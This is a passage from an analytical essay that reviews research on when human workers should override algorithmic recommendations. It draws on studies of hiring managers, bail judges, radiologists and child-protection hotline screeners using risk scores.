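A worker's stake in a decision can also differ from other people's. Albright (2025), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, studied bail judges who received recommendations in some cases but not in others. A lenient recommendation raised the rate of lenient decisions by 30 to 40 percent in marginal cases. Albright attributes this to judges facing less blame for a mistake when a recommendation supports it. If so, a judge who overrides a recommendation takes on a personal risk whether or not the override is right.

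### Managers and judges who overruled the software

Field studies of real overrides began to appear about a decade ago. The two most informative concern fairly simple scoring systems from before the spread of language models. Hoffman, Kahn and Li (2015), in *Discretion in Hiring*, obtained records from 15 firms filling low-skilled service jobs, similar to data entry or call-center work. Turnover was the main problem. The median worker left after 99 days, several weeks of which were paid training.

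The firms introduced an online test that rated applicants green, yellow or red, but let managers hire whomever they liked. The test was introduced at different locations at different times, and workers hired with it stayed about 25 percent longer than those hired without it. Hoffman and colleagues then looked at exceptions, such as hiring a yellow applicant while a green one was still available. On average, managers made 22 percent of the exceptions they could have made with the same applicants and number of jobs.

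Among 445 managers, a rate of exceptions to the test's recommendations one standard deviation higher was associated with hires who stayed in the job for 6 to 7 percent less time, even compared with other managers at the same location. If managers made exceptions only when they knew something the test missed, those who made more of them should instead have hired people who stayed longer.

One objection is that some managers simply had worse green applicants to choose from. To test this, Hoffman and colleagues looked at applicants whom a manager had passed over and then hired in a later month. Passed-over greens stayed about 14 percent longer than the reds hired ahead of them, and passed-over yellows stayed about 12 percent longer. Passed-over greens stayed only 4 percent longer than the yellows hired ahead of them, and that estimate was too noisy to mean much. Managers might also have accepted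 shorter stays in return for more productive workers, but the six firms that supplied figures for output per hour showed no sign of this among high-exception managers.

These results don't show that a ban on exceptions would have been best. The study compares managers who made many exceptions with managers who made fewer, and those who made fewer may have made good ones. The data also omit job offers, so hiring a yellow applicant can look like an exception even if every green applicant had turned the job down. This error is less likely in applicant pools with enough greens to fill every job, and the negative result held when the researchers looked only at those pools.

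Bail decisions allow a more direct comparison with the software. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, examined 37,855 cases that 62 judges decided in a large mid-Atlantic city between October 2016 and March 2020. The judges had to release most defendants before trial while minimizing the number who missed court or were arrested again. A points system scored each defendant from 1 to 6 on each risk and recommended detaining those with the highest score for new arrests. Judges overrode 12 percent of recommendations to release and 54 percent of recommendations to detain.

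It is hard to tell whether these overrides helped, partly because a judge may override out of a general preference for releasing more people, which is a disagreement about policy. Angelova and colleagues therefore compared each judge with the algorithm at the judge's own release rate. For a judge who released 80 percent of defendants, they asked what would have happened if the 80 percent with the lowest scores had gone free instead.

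The researchers also could not know how jailed defendants would have behaved if released. But cases reached the judges more or less by chance, so lenient and strict judges had similar defendants. To estimate how defendants jailed by stricter judges would have behaved, the researchers used the results of judges who released nearly everyone below a given score.

One study found that judges' overrides of an algorithm raised misconduct by the people they released by an average of 2.4 percentage points, or about 15 percent, with release rates held constant. It estimated that 90 percent of the judges did worse than the algorithm, and that nearly 70 percent would have seen less misconduct if they had picked their overrides by flipping a coin.

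The researchers also found that some judges saw reasons to make an exception where there were none. After a defendant in another case was arrested for a serious violent offense while on release, the weaker judges became more likely to jail low-risk defendants. This had no detectable effect on misconduct rates.

This result is less surprising because judges in this court generally decided from a written report before the hearing, without having spoken to the defendant or either lawyer. The hearing took place by video link, usually lasted less than five minutes, and rarely included questions from the judge. The report contained facts outside the formula, such as signs of mental illness, but the judges had little opportunity to learn anything that wasn't already written down. A call screener who can question a caller has a better chance of learning something new, so we should be careful about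 applying the 90 percent figure to other jobs.

### Where people knew more than the record

The remaining 10 percent of judges beat the algorithm. They used information outside the formula differently from their colleagues. They overrode its recommendations about as often, in similar cases, and had similar experience and politics, though they were much less likely to have worked in law enforcement.

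Angelova and colleagues tested this by building a second algorithm that predicted each group's release decisions from recorded facts alone. The better judges outperformed the algorithm that imitated them, so whatever else they were using must have helped. The weaker judges did worse than the algorithm that imitated them, so they would have improved by weighing the recorded facts in their usual way, consistently, and ignoring everything else.

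In a survey, the better judges put far more weight on mental health, substance abuse and financial resources when deciding whether to impose money bail, while the weaker judges put more weight on demographic factors such as race. The better judges were also more likely to release people on conditions such as treatment for addiction, which suggests that some of them improved results by choosing a better action, and not only by making better predictions.

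It is hard to let only the good judges override the algorithm and make the others follow it, because someone has to identify the good ones. The researchers could estimate the share of good judges much more reliably than they could identify them, because the estimates for individual judges were too imprecise. Most employers would have the same trouble. If a worker's overrides are right 60 percent of the time, the employer would need about 100 overrides with known outcomes to distinguish this worker from someone who is right half the time, and in many jobs the outcomes become known slowly or not at all.

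It may be easier to identify the kinds of case in which workers know more. *Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants' Discretionary Power to Override* (Kesavan and Kushwaha, 2020) reports an experiment at a retailer of replacement car parts, where merchants could override a data-driven tool. Overrides reduced profitability by 5.77 percent overall, but they increased profits on products whose sales were still growing and reduced them on mature and declining ones.

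A likely reason is that a growing product has a short sales history, so the tool has less data and the merchant's knowledge of customers is relatively more valuable. In the earlier calculation, this means var(*Z*) is large. For a part that has sold steadily for fifteen years, nearly everything the merchant knows is already in the data, and most of what the merchant adds is error.

Research on sales between businesses found a similar division. *Automation, Decision Making and Business to Business Pricing*, a dissertation on an automated version of a company's salespeople, concluded that the model usually set more profitable prices than the salespeople whose past decisions it had learned from, because it was consistent. It also concluded that human judgment was better for uncommon products and unfamiliar clients.

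Skill and access to information probably matter too, although the evidence is mixed even among doctors. Angelova and colleagues cite research showing that most departures from guidelines for atrial fibrillation, a heart-rhythm disorder, were not justified by measurable differences between patients. They also cite a finding that doctors and their close relatives are less likely than others to follow guidelines on medication, perhaps because they know more. Hoffman and colleagues suspect that a manager's private knowledge is more useful in skilled, complex work than in the jobs they studied. They cite evidence that expert reviewers of scientific proposals pick up information that the applicants' CVs don't contain.

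### How people combine advice with what they know

In the brake pad calculation, the manager had to weight the impression by how much it adds. Experiments suggest that people don't do this. In *Human-Algorithm Collaboration with Private Information*, Balakrishnan, Ferreira and Tong (2026) asked people online to predict demand for 20 products with help from an algorithm's predictions. Participants tended to average their own prediction with the algorithm's, using the same weights whether or not they had valuable private information. This increased prediction error by 20 to 61 percent.

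Suppose a store manager always splits the difference between the software's forecast and their own. In an ordinary week, the software forecasts 20 sets, the manager guesses 30 for no particular reason, and they order 25, which is too many. In another week, the manager has learned that a taxi company is about to service its whole fleet. The two forecasts are again 20 and 30, so the manager orders 25 and runs out. The manager relied too little on the software in the first week and too much in the second, so urging them to always trust it more, or always less, would fix one mistake and make the other worse.

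Balakrishnan and colleagues had more success with two other remedies. Telling people which facts the algorithm used, but not how it used them, reduced prediction error by 25 percent and let them see what the algorithm was missing. In a further experiment, the researchers reduced error by 34 percent by steering participants away from averaging and having them use only their private information to decide how far to depart from the algorithm. In effect, people did better when they asked what they knew that the algorithm didn't use, and how much it mattered, instead of asking what they thought the answer was.

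Professional training doesn't seem to prevent such mistakes. Agarwal, Moehring and two colleagues found in a 2023 study that radiologists gave an AI's predictions too little weight relative to their own readings (abstract in Marginal Revolution's *Against human-AI collaboration*, 2023). The radiologists also failed to allow for the overlap between the two, which both come largely from the same scan. The researchers concluded that unless radiologists can correct these errors, it is usually best to assign each case to either the doctor or the AI alone, and only rarely to a doctor assisted by AI.

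Agarwal and Moehring (2025) reached a similar conclusion about fact-checking, and their work helps explain why people underweight good advice. Participants responded too weakly to confident AI predictions, mainly because they overestimated the precision of their own information and less because they doubted the AI. They resemble a store manager whose error variance is 9 but who believes it is 1. Such a manager would think it cautious to add 4 sets when the right number is 1.5.

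A fact about the case can also mislead someone who doesn't see how it fits into the whole problem. Lee and Sinchaisri's *Exploring non-adoption of tips for sequential decision-making* analyzes what people wrote about a computer game in which they ran a restaurant kitchen. After the fastest cook leaves, the player has to divide four burgers between a sous-chef and a slower server. An algorithm's analysis of earlier players' games showed that the server should cook two of them.

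Many players rejected this tip because they had seen that the server was slow. One reasoned that the server took 12 time steps to cook a burger and the sous-chef only 8, so the server should cook just once. Both figures were right, but the conclusion was wrong, presumably because the sous-chef then becomes a bottleneck. This player finished the last three rounds in 38 steps each, though 34 was possible.

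In the original experiment, with 1,011 participants, 24 to 48 percent followed the algorithm's tip. Earlier players' tip to have the server cook once was weaker but sounded more sensible, and 83 to 88 percent followed it. Yet 19 percent of those who received the algorithm's tip found the best solution by the final round, compared with fewer than 1 percent of everyone else. The players who rejected the algorithm's tip had noticed something real about the case, but the tip already accounted for it.

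However, some players eventually accepted the tip. One found it suspicious but concluded while working out the game that it was correct, and others tried it only after their own plans had failed. Unlike someone making a single bail decision, the players had several rounds to learn from their mistakes.

### Whether better models leave less to correct

As software improves, a worker whose judgment stays the same can go from improving decisions to making them worse. Suppose a worker corrects 60 percent of the software's mistakes but also overrides 10 percent of its correct recommendations. If the software is right in 800 out of 1,000 cases, the worker corrects 120 mistakes and spoils 80 correct recommendations. If a new version is right in 950 cases, the worker corrects only 30 mistakes and spoils 95 correct recommendations. The share of overrides that are right falls from 60 percent to 24 percent.

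A 2024 meta-analysis by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone pooled 106 experimental studies and found that people and AI working together did worse, on average, than the better of the two working alone. The combination tended to beat both when people were better than the AI, but adding a person tended to make the results worse when the AI was better.

Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, looked for gains from combining people and AI on harder and more varied questions. They gave 1,886 questions from nine existing tests to GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2025, and to more than 420 people recruited online. The questions covered general and expert knowledge, long documents, and spotting deception by an AI system. On the questions kept for the comparison, the model was right 68.9 percent of the time and the participants' majority answer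 was right 49.9 percent of the time.

The researchers then combined the two sets of answers, using the human answer when the model's confidence was low. The best version got 69.3 percent right, a gain of 0.4 points, which the study was far too small to distinguish from chance. The model was wrong and the people right on only 8.9 percent of the questions, so even a perfect way of choosing between them could have added at most 8.9 points. The model's confidence was a poor basis for choosing because it was about as high for wrong answers as for right ones, and on the deception questions it was no help at all.

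Showing people the model's suggestions mostly helped them adopt good answers, not catch bad ones. On a set of questions where the model was least confident, participants saw its two most likely answers with brief explanations. Their accuracy rose from 28.4 to 38.3 percent, slightly above the model's own 37.7 percent. But it rose by 17.4 points on the questions the model had answered correctly and by only 5.3 points on those it had got wrong, and the second gain was not statistically significant.

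In one of the deception tests, people did slightly better than the model, 83.3 percent to 81.7 percent. They noticed signs of manipulation familiar from everyday life, while the model was better at detecting technical threats. The participants were laypeople, and experts would presumably do better on the expert questions. But current models are much stronger than GPT-5-mini, so there are probably fewer questions that a layperson would get right and the model would get wrong.

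These experiments provide little evidence about broken-leg cases, though. Xu and colleagues' participants answered the same questions as the model, so they could help only by reasoning better or by knowing more about the world, whereas the third premise concerns workers who have facts about the case that the software lacks.

Better software doesn't by itself make those facts less valuable. In the brake pad calculation, a new version that makes better use of its data improves the forecasts but leaves *Z* unchanged, so a manager who weighs the impression correctly adds exactly as much as before. *Z* shrinks only when more of what the manager knows gets into the data, which may well happen now that language models can read emails, notes and recordings of calls. A store that gives its software the manager's correspondence with the taxi company no longer needs the manager to remember the fleet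 service.

The two calculations give different results because they describe different workers. The manager changes the forecast only to account for something the software left out. The worker who overrides 10 percent of correct answers is reconsidering questions that the software has mostly answered correctly, and has less to gain from this as the software improves.

Sorting cases between people and machines raises a similar problem. Agarwal and Moehring found that the best policy in their setting was to automate the cases where the AI was confident and send the uncertain ones to people, along with the AI's prediction. Helping people with AI predictions added negligible benefit compared with this selective automation. The policy seems a sensible use of human time if people contribute general skill. But a model's confidence is calculated from the data it has, so a fact missing from the data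 can't change it. The formula's confidence in the professor's case was 90 percent, so under this policy nobody would have looked at it. Employers that sort cases by confidence also need a way for workers who learn such a fact to take the case back.

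## Child-protection screening as a test of the argument

We can check the second and third premises together at child-protection hotlines, because researchers have studied both what screeners know that a risk score leaves out and what happens to families after the decision. Much of this research comes from Allegheny County.

### Who sees the score and who can overrule it

*How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues, 2022) describes the screening process in Allegheny County. A caseworker takes the call, searches the county's records, writes a report with a recommendation and only then runs the tool, so caseworkers have usually formed a view before they see the score. A supervisor then reads the report and the score and makes the final decision.

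Most of the Allegheny studies concern the tool's first version, which the county used from August 2016 to November 2018. That version still predicted new reports as well as removals, and its data included public benefit records. The screen showed the highest score that any child received from either model. If a child's removal score was 18 or more, the screen also showed a "mandatory" flag, and only a supervisor could close the report.

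Screeners already had access to the county's records before 2016. But they had little guidance on how to use them, and the county couldn't tell whether a screener had looked at them (Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan, 2026, *Algorithms, Humans, and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems*). The investigators who later visit families work in separate offices and never see the score, so their findings are a partly independent check on the hotline's decisions.

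### When the screen showed the wrong score

From August 2016 to December 2017, a software fault caused some of the tool's database queries to wrongly return zeros, so a family's history could look shorter than it was. Most displayed scores were correct or close, but some were far off. For *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova recalculated the scores that the screen should have shown and looked at what screeners had done.

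Among reports with a displayed score of 11 to 15, screeners investigated almost 60 percent of those whose correct score was higher, and only about 30 percent of the rest. If they had simply followed the number shown, they would have investigated reports with the same displayed score equally often, whatever the correct score was. The investigators' findings supported the screeners' decisions, since more than half of the investigated families with understated scores went on to receive services, compared with 15 percent of the others in that range.

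Screeners were worse at catching scores that were too high. They treated most of these reports much like correctly scored ones, except in the top band. They investigated 66 percent of all reports that showed a mandatory flag, and 57 percent of those that showed one by mistake. An extended 2022 version of *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* adjusts for the screener, the month and the type of allegation, and finds a slight tendency to follow mistaken flags. A mistaken flag roughly doubled the odds of an investigation, though this estimate is imprecise.

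Workers mostly didn't follow the wrong scores. They could still listen to the caller and open the county's records, where they could see the missing history. A screener who saw several earlier reports next to a low score had something like Meehl's broken leg, a plain fact the formula had missed. This supports the second premise, but it doesn't show whether screeners can improve on the score when the software works.

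Screeners' apparent skill at spotting errors may partly have been indifference to the score. Someone who ignored the score and decided from the records alone would also agree more with the correct score than with the displayed one, because the correct score summarizes those records. Screeners didn't ignore the tool completely, though. After it was introduced, they investigated 71 percent of the reports that qualified for a mandatory flag, up from 58 percent, while the overall investigation rate stayed at about 45 percent. The fault also didn't affect cases at random, so families with understated scores may have differed from the others in ways that screeners would have noticed anyway.

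### What workers knew that the score did not

In July 2021, Cheng and colleagues watched and interviewed nine Allegheny caseworkers and four supervisors. One caseworker had a report that a judge had ordered the office to look into after a child's juvenile court hearing. The family had been reported several times before and had used public behavioral health services more than 50 times, and the score was 20. But the caseworker wanted to close the report because the child was already in custody and an investigation would achieve nothing.

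Other cases were less clear-cut. A friend reported a mother of four for using drugs and neglecting the children. The score was 11, which the caseworker thought low, but some of the children were young, some had serious dental problems, and one had recently been reported for truancy. The caseworker recommended an investigation and said one or two of these concerns alone would not have been enough. Workers also described anonymous callers who repeated an allegation that the office had just investigated and dismissed, and divorced parents who reported each other in retaliation.

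Checklists lose this kind of detail too, as the comparison of Washington Assessment of Risk Model scores with caseworkers' notes showed.

Workers were sometimes wrong, however, about which information the tool used. One caseworker complained to Cheng and colleagues that it would ignore even an allegation that "Dad killed Mom in front of the kids". That was true of the first version, but the developers had added the allegation to the second, which the county had introduced more than two years before the interviews. Others thought that receiving welfare raised a family's score. The second version no longer used benefit records, and the county had said that receiving benefits was associated with a lower score from the tool for 45 percent of families. A supervisor pointed out that other records associated with poverty could still raise a family's score.

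These misunderstandings can lead a worker to count a serious allegation twice, by raising the risk to account for it when the score already includes it. The store manager made the same mistake with the cold weather.

Screeners were also assessing something different from what the tool predicts. They asked callers whether there was food in the fridge, whether the children had sheets on their beds and whether the parents had drug problems. These questions are mostly about a child's safety now, while the model predicts a court's decision within two years. A screener may therefore be right to close a report even when its high score is accurate. Cheng and colleagues warn that measuring workers against the tool's target may mean judging them on "a game that they are not playing".

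### How teams talked about the scores

People may describe their reasoning differently in an interview than at work. Martin Eiermann and three co-authors, including Wildeman, avoided this problem by studying verbatim transcripts of 41 meetings in Douglas County, Colorado. Teams there discussed 207 reports, spending about 12 minutes on each. Some teams could see a score from 1 to 20 for the risk of removal within two years, but only after they had reached an initial view. The model calculated this score from 460 predictors and used nothing from the current report.

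Teams ignored scores in the middle of the range. One caseworker said of a score of 12, "That's a very neutral number for me." The screen also showed the percentage of children removed from home at each score, but the teams never discussed it. This may not have mattered much, because the predicted chance of removal changed only moderately in the middle of the scale. It was below 5 percent for scores under 9 and 35 percent for a score of 20.

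Very high and very low scores got more attention. When such a score matched the team's view, members said that it made sense and went on to the next report. The researchers never saw anyone question a matching score. When a score did not match, members looked for faults in the tool and rarely reconsidered the decision. They said that the tool relied too much on family history, gave too much weight to factors such as alcohol, and had no information about the context.

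Some of this criticism was correct. In one case a child had been injured in a fight with their mother, and a caseworker said that without the family's earlier records the score would have been 1, because the tool didn't use the description of the injury. But caseworkers also assumed that parents' criminal records pushed scores up, although the Douglas County model didn't use those records.

The researchers found only two cases in which a high score changed the decision. In one, the team had planned to close a report of physical abuse, but after seeing a score of 16 they reconsidered some cuts that might have been scratches and decided they couldn't rule out abuse. In the other, a score of 20 on a report of sexual abuse led the team to contact colleagues who were already reviewing an earlier report about the child. Across all the decisions, the researchers found no significant association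 between score and outcome.

This one-sided scrutiny fits the suspicion that the appeals to context were rationalizations. But a team that was usually right could behave the same way, and the transcripts don't cover what happened to the families afterward. One team closed a report of suspected neglect that had a score of 19. A caseworker reasoned that the child wasn't malnourished and had soap to wash with, "even if it's small pieces". That could be a fair reading of life in a poor household, or the team could have missed a warning.

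### What happened when agencies introduced scores

The strongest evidence for scores comes from trials that gave them to only some workers. In *Better Together?*, access to a score reduced child injuries by 29 percent. Injuries are a more convincing outcome than most in this field because, unlike removals, they are not decisions made by the child-protection agency.

Workers in that trial improved by examining other information more carefully, not by copying the score. They directed investigations toward children at greater risk of harm, even among children with the same predicted risk. The study also simulated decisions by the algorithm alone and concluded that people and software together did better. A plausible explanation is that the score summarized a long history, leaving workers more time for the allegation itself. This study supports the third premise more than any other child-protection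 study does, though workers became better at using case-specific information because they had a score. The study acknowledges a link to the research program that built the tools. Families in the county were also less diverse than in Allegheny, and only 4 percent of the children involved with the agency were Black.

Baron and colleagues tested scores at a later stage, when supervisors decide which investigations need closer attention. Their trial in Northampton County, Pennsylvania, covered 4,752 referrals (reports about children) over 14 months. When supervisors had a score, they placed more of the highest-risk children in foster care and provided more services to that group, while little changed for lower-risk children. They found no evidence that the score widened racial disparities. Later maltreatment reports fell, which is encouraging but hard to interpret, because some of the children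 no longer lived in the home that people had been reporting.

Scores can also have little effect. Haim and Vaithianathan (2026), in *Predictive Algorithms in the Frontlines of the Administrative State*, studied a large county in the western United States that introduced a scoring tool in December 2021. For technical reasons, teams could see the score in morning meetings but not in afternoon ones, which created conditions close to an experiment. Using about 130,000 records from 2020 to 2023, they report that access to the score led teams to investigate fewer low-risk reports and to send more of the remaining ones to a less intrusive track. Access had no such effect on high-risk reports, and the effects faded over time.

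This draft deserves less weight than the randomized trials. It relies on comparing morning and afternoon meetings before and after the tool arrived, but later says that unreliable timestamps made this comparison impossible. In one place it attributes the overall result to more investigations of low-risk reports, which contradicts its main finding. A small effect is still consistent with the results from Douglas County, where teams saw the scores and mostly kept to their decisions.

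### Why the findings on race seem to conflict

Two Allegheny studies seem to disagree about what reduced racial disparities. Cheng and colleagues credit the workers, and Rittenhouse and colleagues credit the tool.

Cheng and colleagues compared the county's decisions between August 2016 and May 2018 with a hypothetical rule of investigating every child with a score of 15 or more and closing all other reports. Under the rule, 71 percent of Black children and 51 percent of white children would have been investigated, a gap of 20 percentage points. Workers who had the tool investigated 61.8 percent of Black children and 52.8 percent of white children, a gap of 9 points. They closed reports that met the rule's threshold for 22.3 percent of all Black children and 17.6 percent of all white children, and investigated reports below the threshold for 13.1 percent and 19.5 percent, respectively. One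 supervisor said that reducing the gap was "not the intention, just the outcome".

Rittenhouse and colleagues compared screeners' decisions before and after the tool was introduced, using 79,725 reports, mostly of neglect, from 2010 to 2019. Before the tool, screeners were 10.9 percentage points more likely to investigate a report involving a Black child than one involving a white child. The tool reduced this gap by 3.3 points and the gap in removals within three months by 1.7 points, or nearly half, though the removals estimate is less certain. Two of the three authors built the tool for the county, which they disclose.

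The findings are compatible because the studies use different baselines. Cheng and colleagues also report a gap of 11.3 points before the tool, so both studies find that the gap was smaller when workers used the tool than when they worked without it. Rittenhouse and colleagues object that full automation is theoretical, since the county never meant the tool to run without people. But the comparison with full automation shows what would happen if screeners deferred to every score.

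The tool helped to narrow the workers' gap even though its own gap was larger, at 20 points. It did so mainly among the highest-risk reports. Before the tool, even among reports with scores of 18 to 20, screeners were 9.2 points more likely to investigate those involving Black children. The county then made investigation the default for nearly all reports in that range. This raised the investigation rate for both groups, but more for white children, and the gap in that range fell by 6 points. For other reports, screeners continued to use their own judgment, so the tool's overall gap didn't carry over into their decisions.

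We should be less sure that the tool caused the whole improvement. Cheng and colleagues caution that other policies were changing at the time, and the extended version of *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, which covers a shorter period, found no significant effect of the tool on racial disparities. Rittenhouse and colleagues have more data and found no sign that the gap was already closing. But in their yearly figures the gap partly reopened later, and only the fall among the highest-risk reports lasted.

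A smaller gap between groups isn't necessarily better, because if children in one group face more danger, investigating both groups equally often would leave some of them unprotected. Rittenhouse and colleagues therefore looked at cases in which the county closed a report but the child was removed within six months. The rate of these apparent mistakes fell by 22 percent for white children and 11 percent for Black children. The rate of investigations that confirmed no allegation fell by 18 percent for both. Among the highest-risk reports, however, more investigations ended without a removal, which may mean more needless intrusion or more families getting help in time.

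### What the studies leave open about overrides

The studies make different comparisons and use different measures of a good decision, so a result favoring scores in one can be consistent with a result favoring workers in another.

| Study | What it compares | How it judges the decisions |
|---|---|---|
| *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* | Decisions made with correct and incorrect scores | Agreement with the correct score, and services after an investigation |
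| Cheng and colleagues | Workers with the tool and a rule that follows every score | Racial gaps, later removals and later reports |
| Rittenhouse and colleagues | Workers before and after the tool | Racial gaps, later removals and confirmed allegations |
| *Better Together?* | Workers with and without a score, and a simulated algorithm alone | Child injuries |
| Baron and colleagues | Supervisors with and without a score | Later reports of maltreatment |

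The most direct test of the third premise would give two groups of workers the same score and allow only one group to override it. None of these studies did this. Workers with a score can do better than workers without one even if most of their overrides are mistakes.

Cheng and colleagues compared the accuracy of workers and the tool. They counted an investigation as correct if a court removed the child within two years or someone reported the child again within two months. They counted a closed report as correct if neither happened. The rule that followed every score was right 51 percent of the time, compared with 46.5 percent for workers with the tool. By this measure, the overrides lowered accuracy. But the measure uses outcomes close to those the tool was trained to predict, and the decisions affect those outcomes. If a screener closes a report, a removal becomes less likely whether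 or not the child is in danger.

Rittenhouse and colleagues' findings also count against the third premise in one respect, because the clearest gains came among the highest-risk reports, where the county had made overriding harder. This suggests that when a score is very high, requiring a supervisor to justify disagreement is better than leaving the choice entirely to the screener. It doesn't show that a complete ban on overrides would have worked better, because supervisors could always close a flagged report.

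### Whether experience helps

The screeners who weren't misled by the faulty Allegheny scores had learned the job before the tool existed, so they were used to reading the raw records. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* asks whether screeners who start after the tool is introduced will do as well, but has no data on this. Haim and Vaithianathan suggest that less experienced screeners may rely more on the score, but they couldn't test this either. They also note that experienced staff aren't necessarily better at predicting risk.

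Experience alone may not improve screeners' predictions. According to Rittenhouse and colleagues, call screeners in Allegheny didn't learn what happened to families after the decision, except in rare cases where a child died or nearly died. Someone who makes thousands of decisions without finding out which were right may become more confident without becoming more accurate. Screeners would also learn from those rare cases mainly about closed reports that ended badly, and almost nothing about unnecessary investigations.

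Experience could still help, because someone who has spent years searching the database knows where a family's history should appear and may notice when a score doesn't fit it. If this protected Allegheny from the faulty scores, the protection will weaken as experienced staff leave, unless the county teaches newcomers to work from the records.

### Binding workers to the score

If advisory scores have little effect, an agency may want to make them binding. Haim and Vaithianathan describe a dilemma in which a tool either changes little or needs a rule to enforce it. Two US states responded to this dilemma in opposite ways. UConn Today's *Too Hot or Too Cold?* reports the findings of social work researchers Emily Bosk and Megan Feely, who reviewed the states' policies and interviewed caseworkers and supervisors.

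Both states used the risk assessment from Structured Decision Making, the checklist system. A caseworker answers questions about the family, such as whether anyone has reported it before or whether the main caregiver has a mental health problem, and the answers produce a rating of low, medium, high or intensive risk. Its developers meant agencies to combine this rating with professional judgment but never explained how.

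In one state, the legislature had made the assessment mandatory, and workers said they couldn't base a decision on anything else. Some changed the scores, up or down, to get the result they thought the family needed. Others followed the form and escalated cases they would not have considered risky. Feely gives the example of parents who take antidepressants and have an autistic child, and who are labeled at risk for reasons they can't change.

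In the other state, workers had to complete the form, but most ignored it and relied on their own judgment and discussions with their supervisors. They could respond to each family's circumstances, but the state lost the consistency it had wanted from the form. Lipsky's observation that front-line staff in effect make the policy applies to both states, although only one officially allowed this.

An altered answer may well produce the right decision for the family, but it hides the worker's disagreement with the form's result from a supervisor who opens the file. The agency then can't check whether the worker was right or learn that the form handles certain families badly. If developers later train a model on those records, the model will also learn from the false answers. By contrast, when an Allegheny supervisor rejects a mandatory flag and writes down the reason, the county can compare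 that reason with what happens to the family.

Workers could easily alter the checklist because they filled it in themselves. The Allegheny tool takes most of its data from county databases, so a screener has fewer answers to change. But staff still enter the basic details of each new report, and a caseworker who has to work with the score has a motive to choose those details to influence it.

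## How workers question and reinterpret a recommendation

The argument's fourth premise is that workers will question recommendations when they should. To judge it, we need to know what "questioning" means, because people use the word for at least five different acts.

### Five acts

Interrogation means working out how a machine's recommendation relates to one's own evidence before accepting or rejecting it. The term comes from Lebovitz, Lifshitz-Assaf and Levina (2022), who observed radiologists at a teaching hospital in a large US city for *To Engage or Not to Engage with AI for Critical Judgments*. Software circled spots on lung scans that might be cancer, and the radiologists enlarged each spot and studied the tissue around it before deciding.

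Workers reinterpret an output when they give it a narrower or different meaning than its label suggests. In the same hospital, a second program marked areas on mammograms that it had classified as malignant. One breast radiologist treated such a mark as a prompt to look rather than a diagnosis, taking it to mean only "This is weird; what do you want to do with it?"

A worker who departs from a recommendation overrides it, whether or not they have interrogated it. A third program at the hospital estimated the age of children's bones from x-rays. *Diagnostic Doubt and Artificial Intelligence* (Lebovitz, 2019), an earlier paper on the same fieldwork, describes a radiologist who recorded a bone age of 19 years when the program's estimate was 17 years and 4 months. Both figures counted as normal for the 18-year-old patient, so the override did not change the conclusion.

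Contestation occurs when a person challenges a decision that affects them. Cheon and Erickson (2025) interviewed Amazon warehouse workers for *Fulfillment of the Work Games*. One worker had to convince managers that an hour the tracking system had recorded as a break was working time.

A covert workaround changes the system's input, and therefore its output, without anyone learning that the worker disagreed. Examples include the warehouse workers who did quick tasks first to keep up their measured speed and the caseworkers who altered checklist answers.

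These distinctions matter when an employer tries to measure questioning. A radiologist who studies a marked spot for two minutes and then agrees with the tool has interrogated it thoroughly, but the record shows only agreement. An employer that counts overrides would instead credit a colleague who dismissed the same mark at a glance, without interrogating the tool. A worker who contests a decision has to persuade someone with the power to change it, whereas a covert workaround needs nobody's agreement and doesn't appear in a count of overrides.

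### Three departments with similar tools

Over ten months beginning in January 2019, Lebovitz and colleagues spent more than 500 hours watching 40 radiologists in three departments. They took notes on over 1,000 diagnoses.

Each department used a neural network that had performed about as well as radiologists in published tests but did not give reasons for its results. The radiologists formed their own opinions before looking at the tool's results. In all three departments, their opinions differed from the tool's results more often than they agreed.

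| | Lung cancer | Breast cancer | Bone age |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Main evidence** | CT scans, which show the chest in thin slices | Mammograms, sometimes with ultrasound | One x-ray of the hand |
| **What the tool added** | Circles around possible growths | Shapes over suspicious areas | An age in years and months |
| **Workload** | Heavy, but the study gives no figure | Over 100 patients a day, at under three minutes each | Seven or eight a day, among 40 to 50 other diagnoses |
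| **Usual response to a different result** | Examined it, then often changed the diagnosis | Glanced at it, then dismissed it | Looked at the same x-ray again, then kept the first opinion |

Only the lung department regularly built the tool's results into its diagnoses.

### How the lung radiologists checked a mark

To diagnose lung cancer, radiologists first look for nodules, small growths that look like white circles on a CT scan. Blood vessels and bone can look the same, and a single scan may contain hundreds of harmless white circles. The radiologists worried about missing a nodule, particularly behind a rib. They worked through a scan roughly as follows.

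1. The radiologist searches the scan without the tool, first in slices 5 millimeters thick and then in slices of 1 millimeter, and forms an opinion.
2. A click brings up the tool's circles. If they match the radiologist's own findings, the radiologist finishes the report.
3. If they don't match, the radiologist zooms in on each circled area and scrolls back and forth through the neighboring slices. A shape that continues from slice to slice is probably a blood vessel, while one that stops abruptly may be a nodule.
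4. The radiologist changes the contrast to judge the area's size, shape and density.
5. The radiologist opens the patient's earlier scans. A small nodule that hasn't grown in five years is probably harmless.
6. The radiologist then rejects the tool's result, accepts it, or combines it with the first opinion in a new diagnosis.

One radiologist found that the tool had circled three places missing from their own list. The radiologist checked all three, rejected one and added the other two. A colleague checked two unexpected circles, saw that both were normal bone protruding into the picture, and kept the original diagnosis with more confidence.

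These checks took extra time on days that were already full. Lebovitz and colleagues did not measure how much, so we don't know whether a typical check took twenty seconds or several minutes. The radiologists thought the checks were worth the time. When the tool failed to load one afternoon, one of them messaged and then phoned a technician, worked on another case while waiting, and reluctantly finished the diagnosis without the tool.

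### Why the other two departments did not

Breast radiologists could have done much the same, since they too could zoom in, scroll and compare earlier images, and did so when forming their own opinion. But when the tool marked something they had judged normal, they took a brief look and moved on. One doctor's phrase for this was "blow so many things off". They also kept to their opinion when the tool did not mark an area that worried them.

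The bone-age radiologists tried harder to understand the tool but had little information to help them. To judge a child's bone age, they compare an x-ray of the hand with a book of standard pictures, one for each year of age. One radiologist put a boy between 8 and 9, saw that the tool's estimate was nearly 10, and said, "Now I'm going to try to find why it said that." The radiologist could only check the same x-ray and book again, saw nothing new and kept the original estimate.

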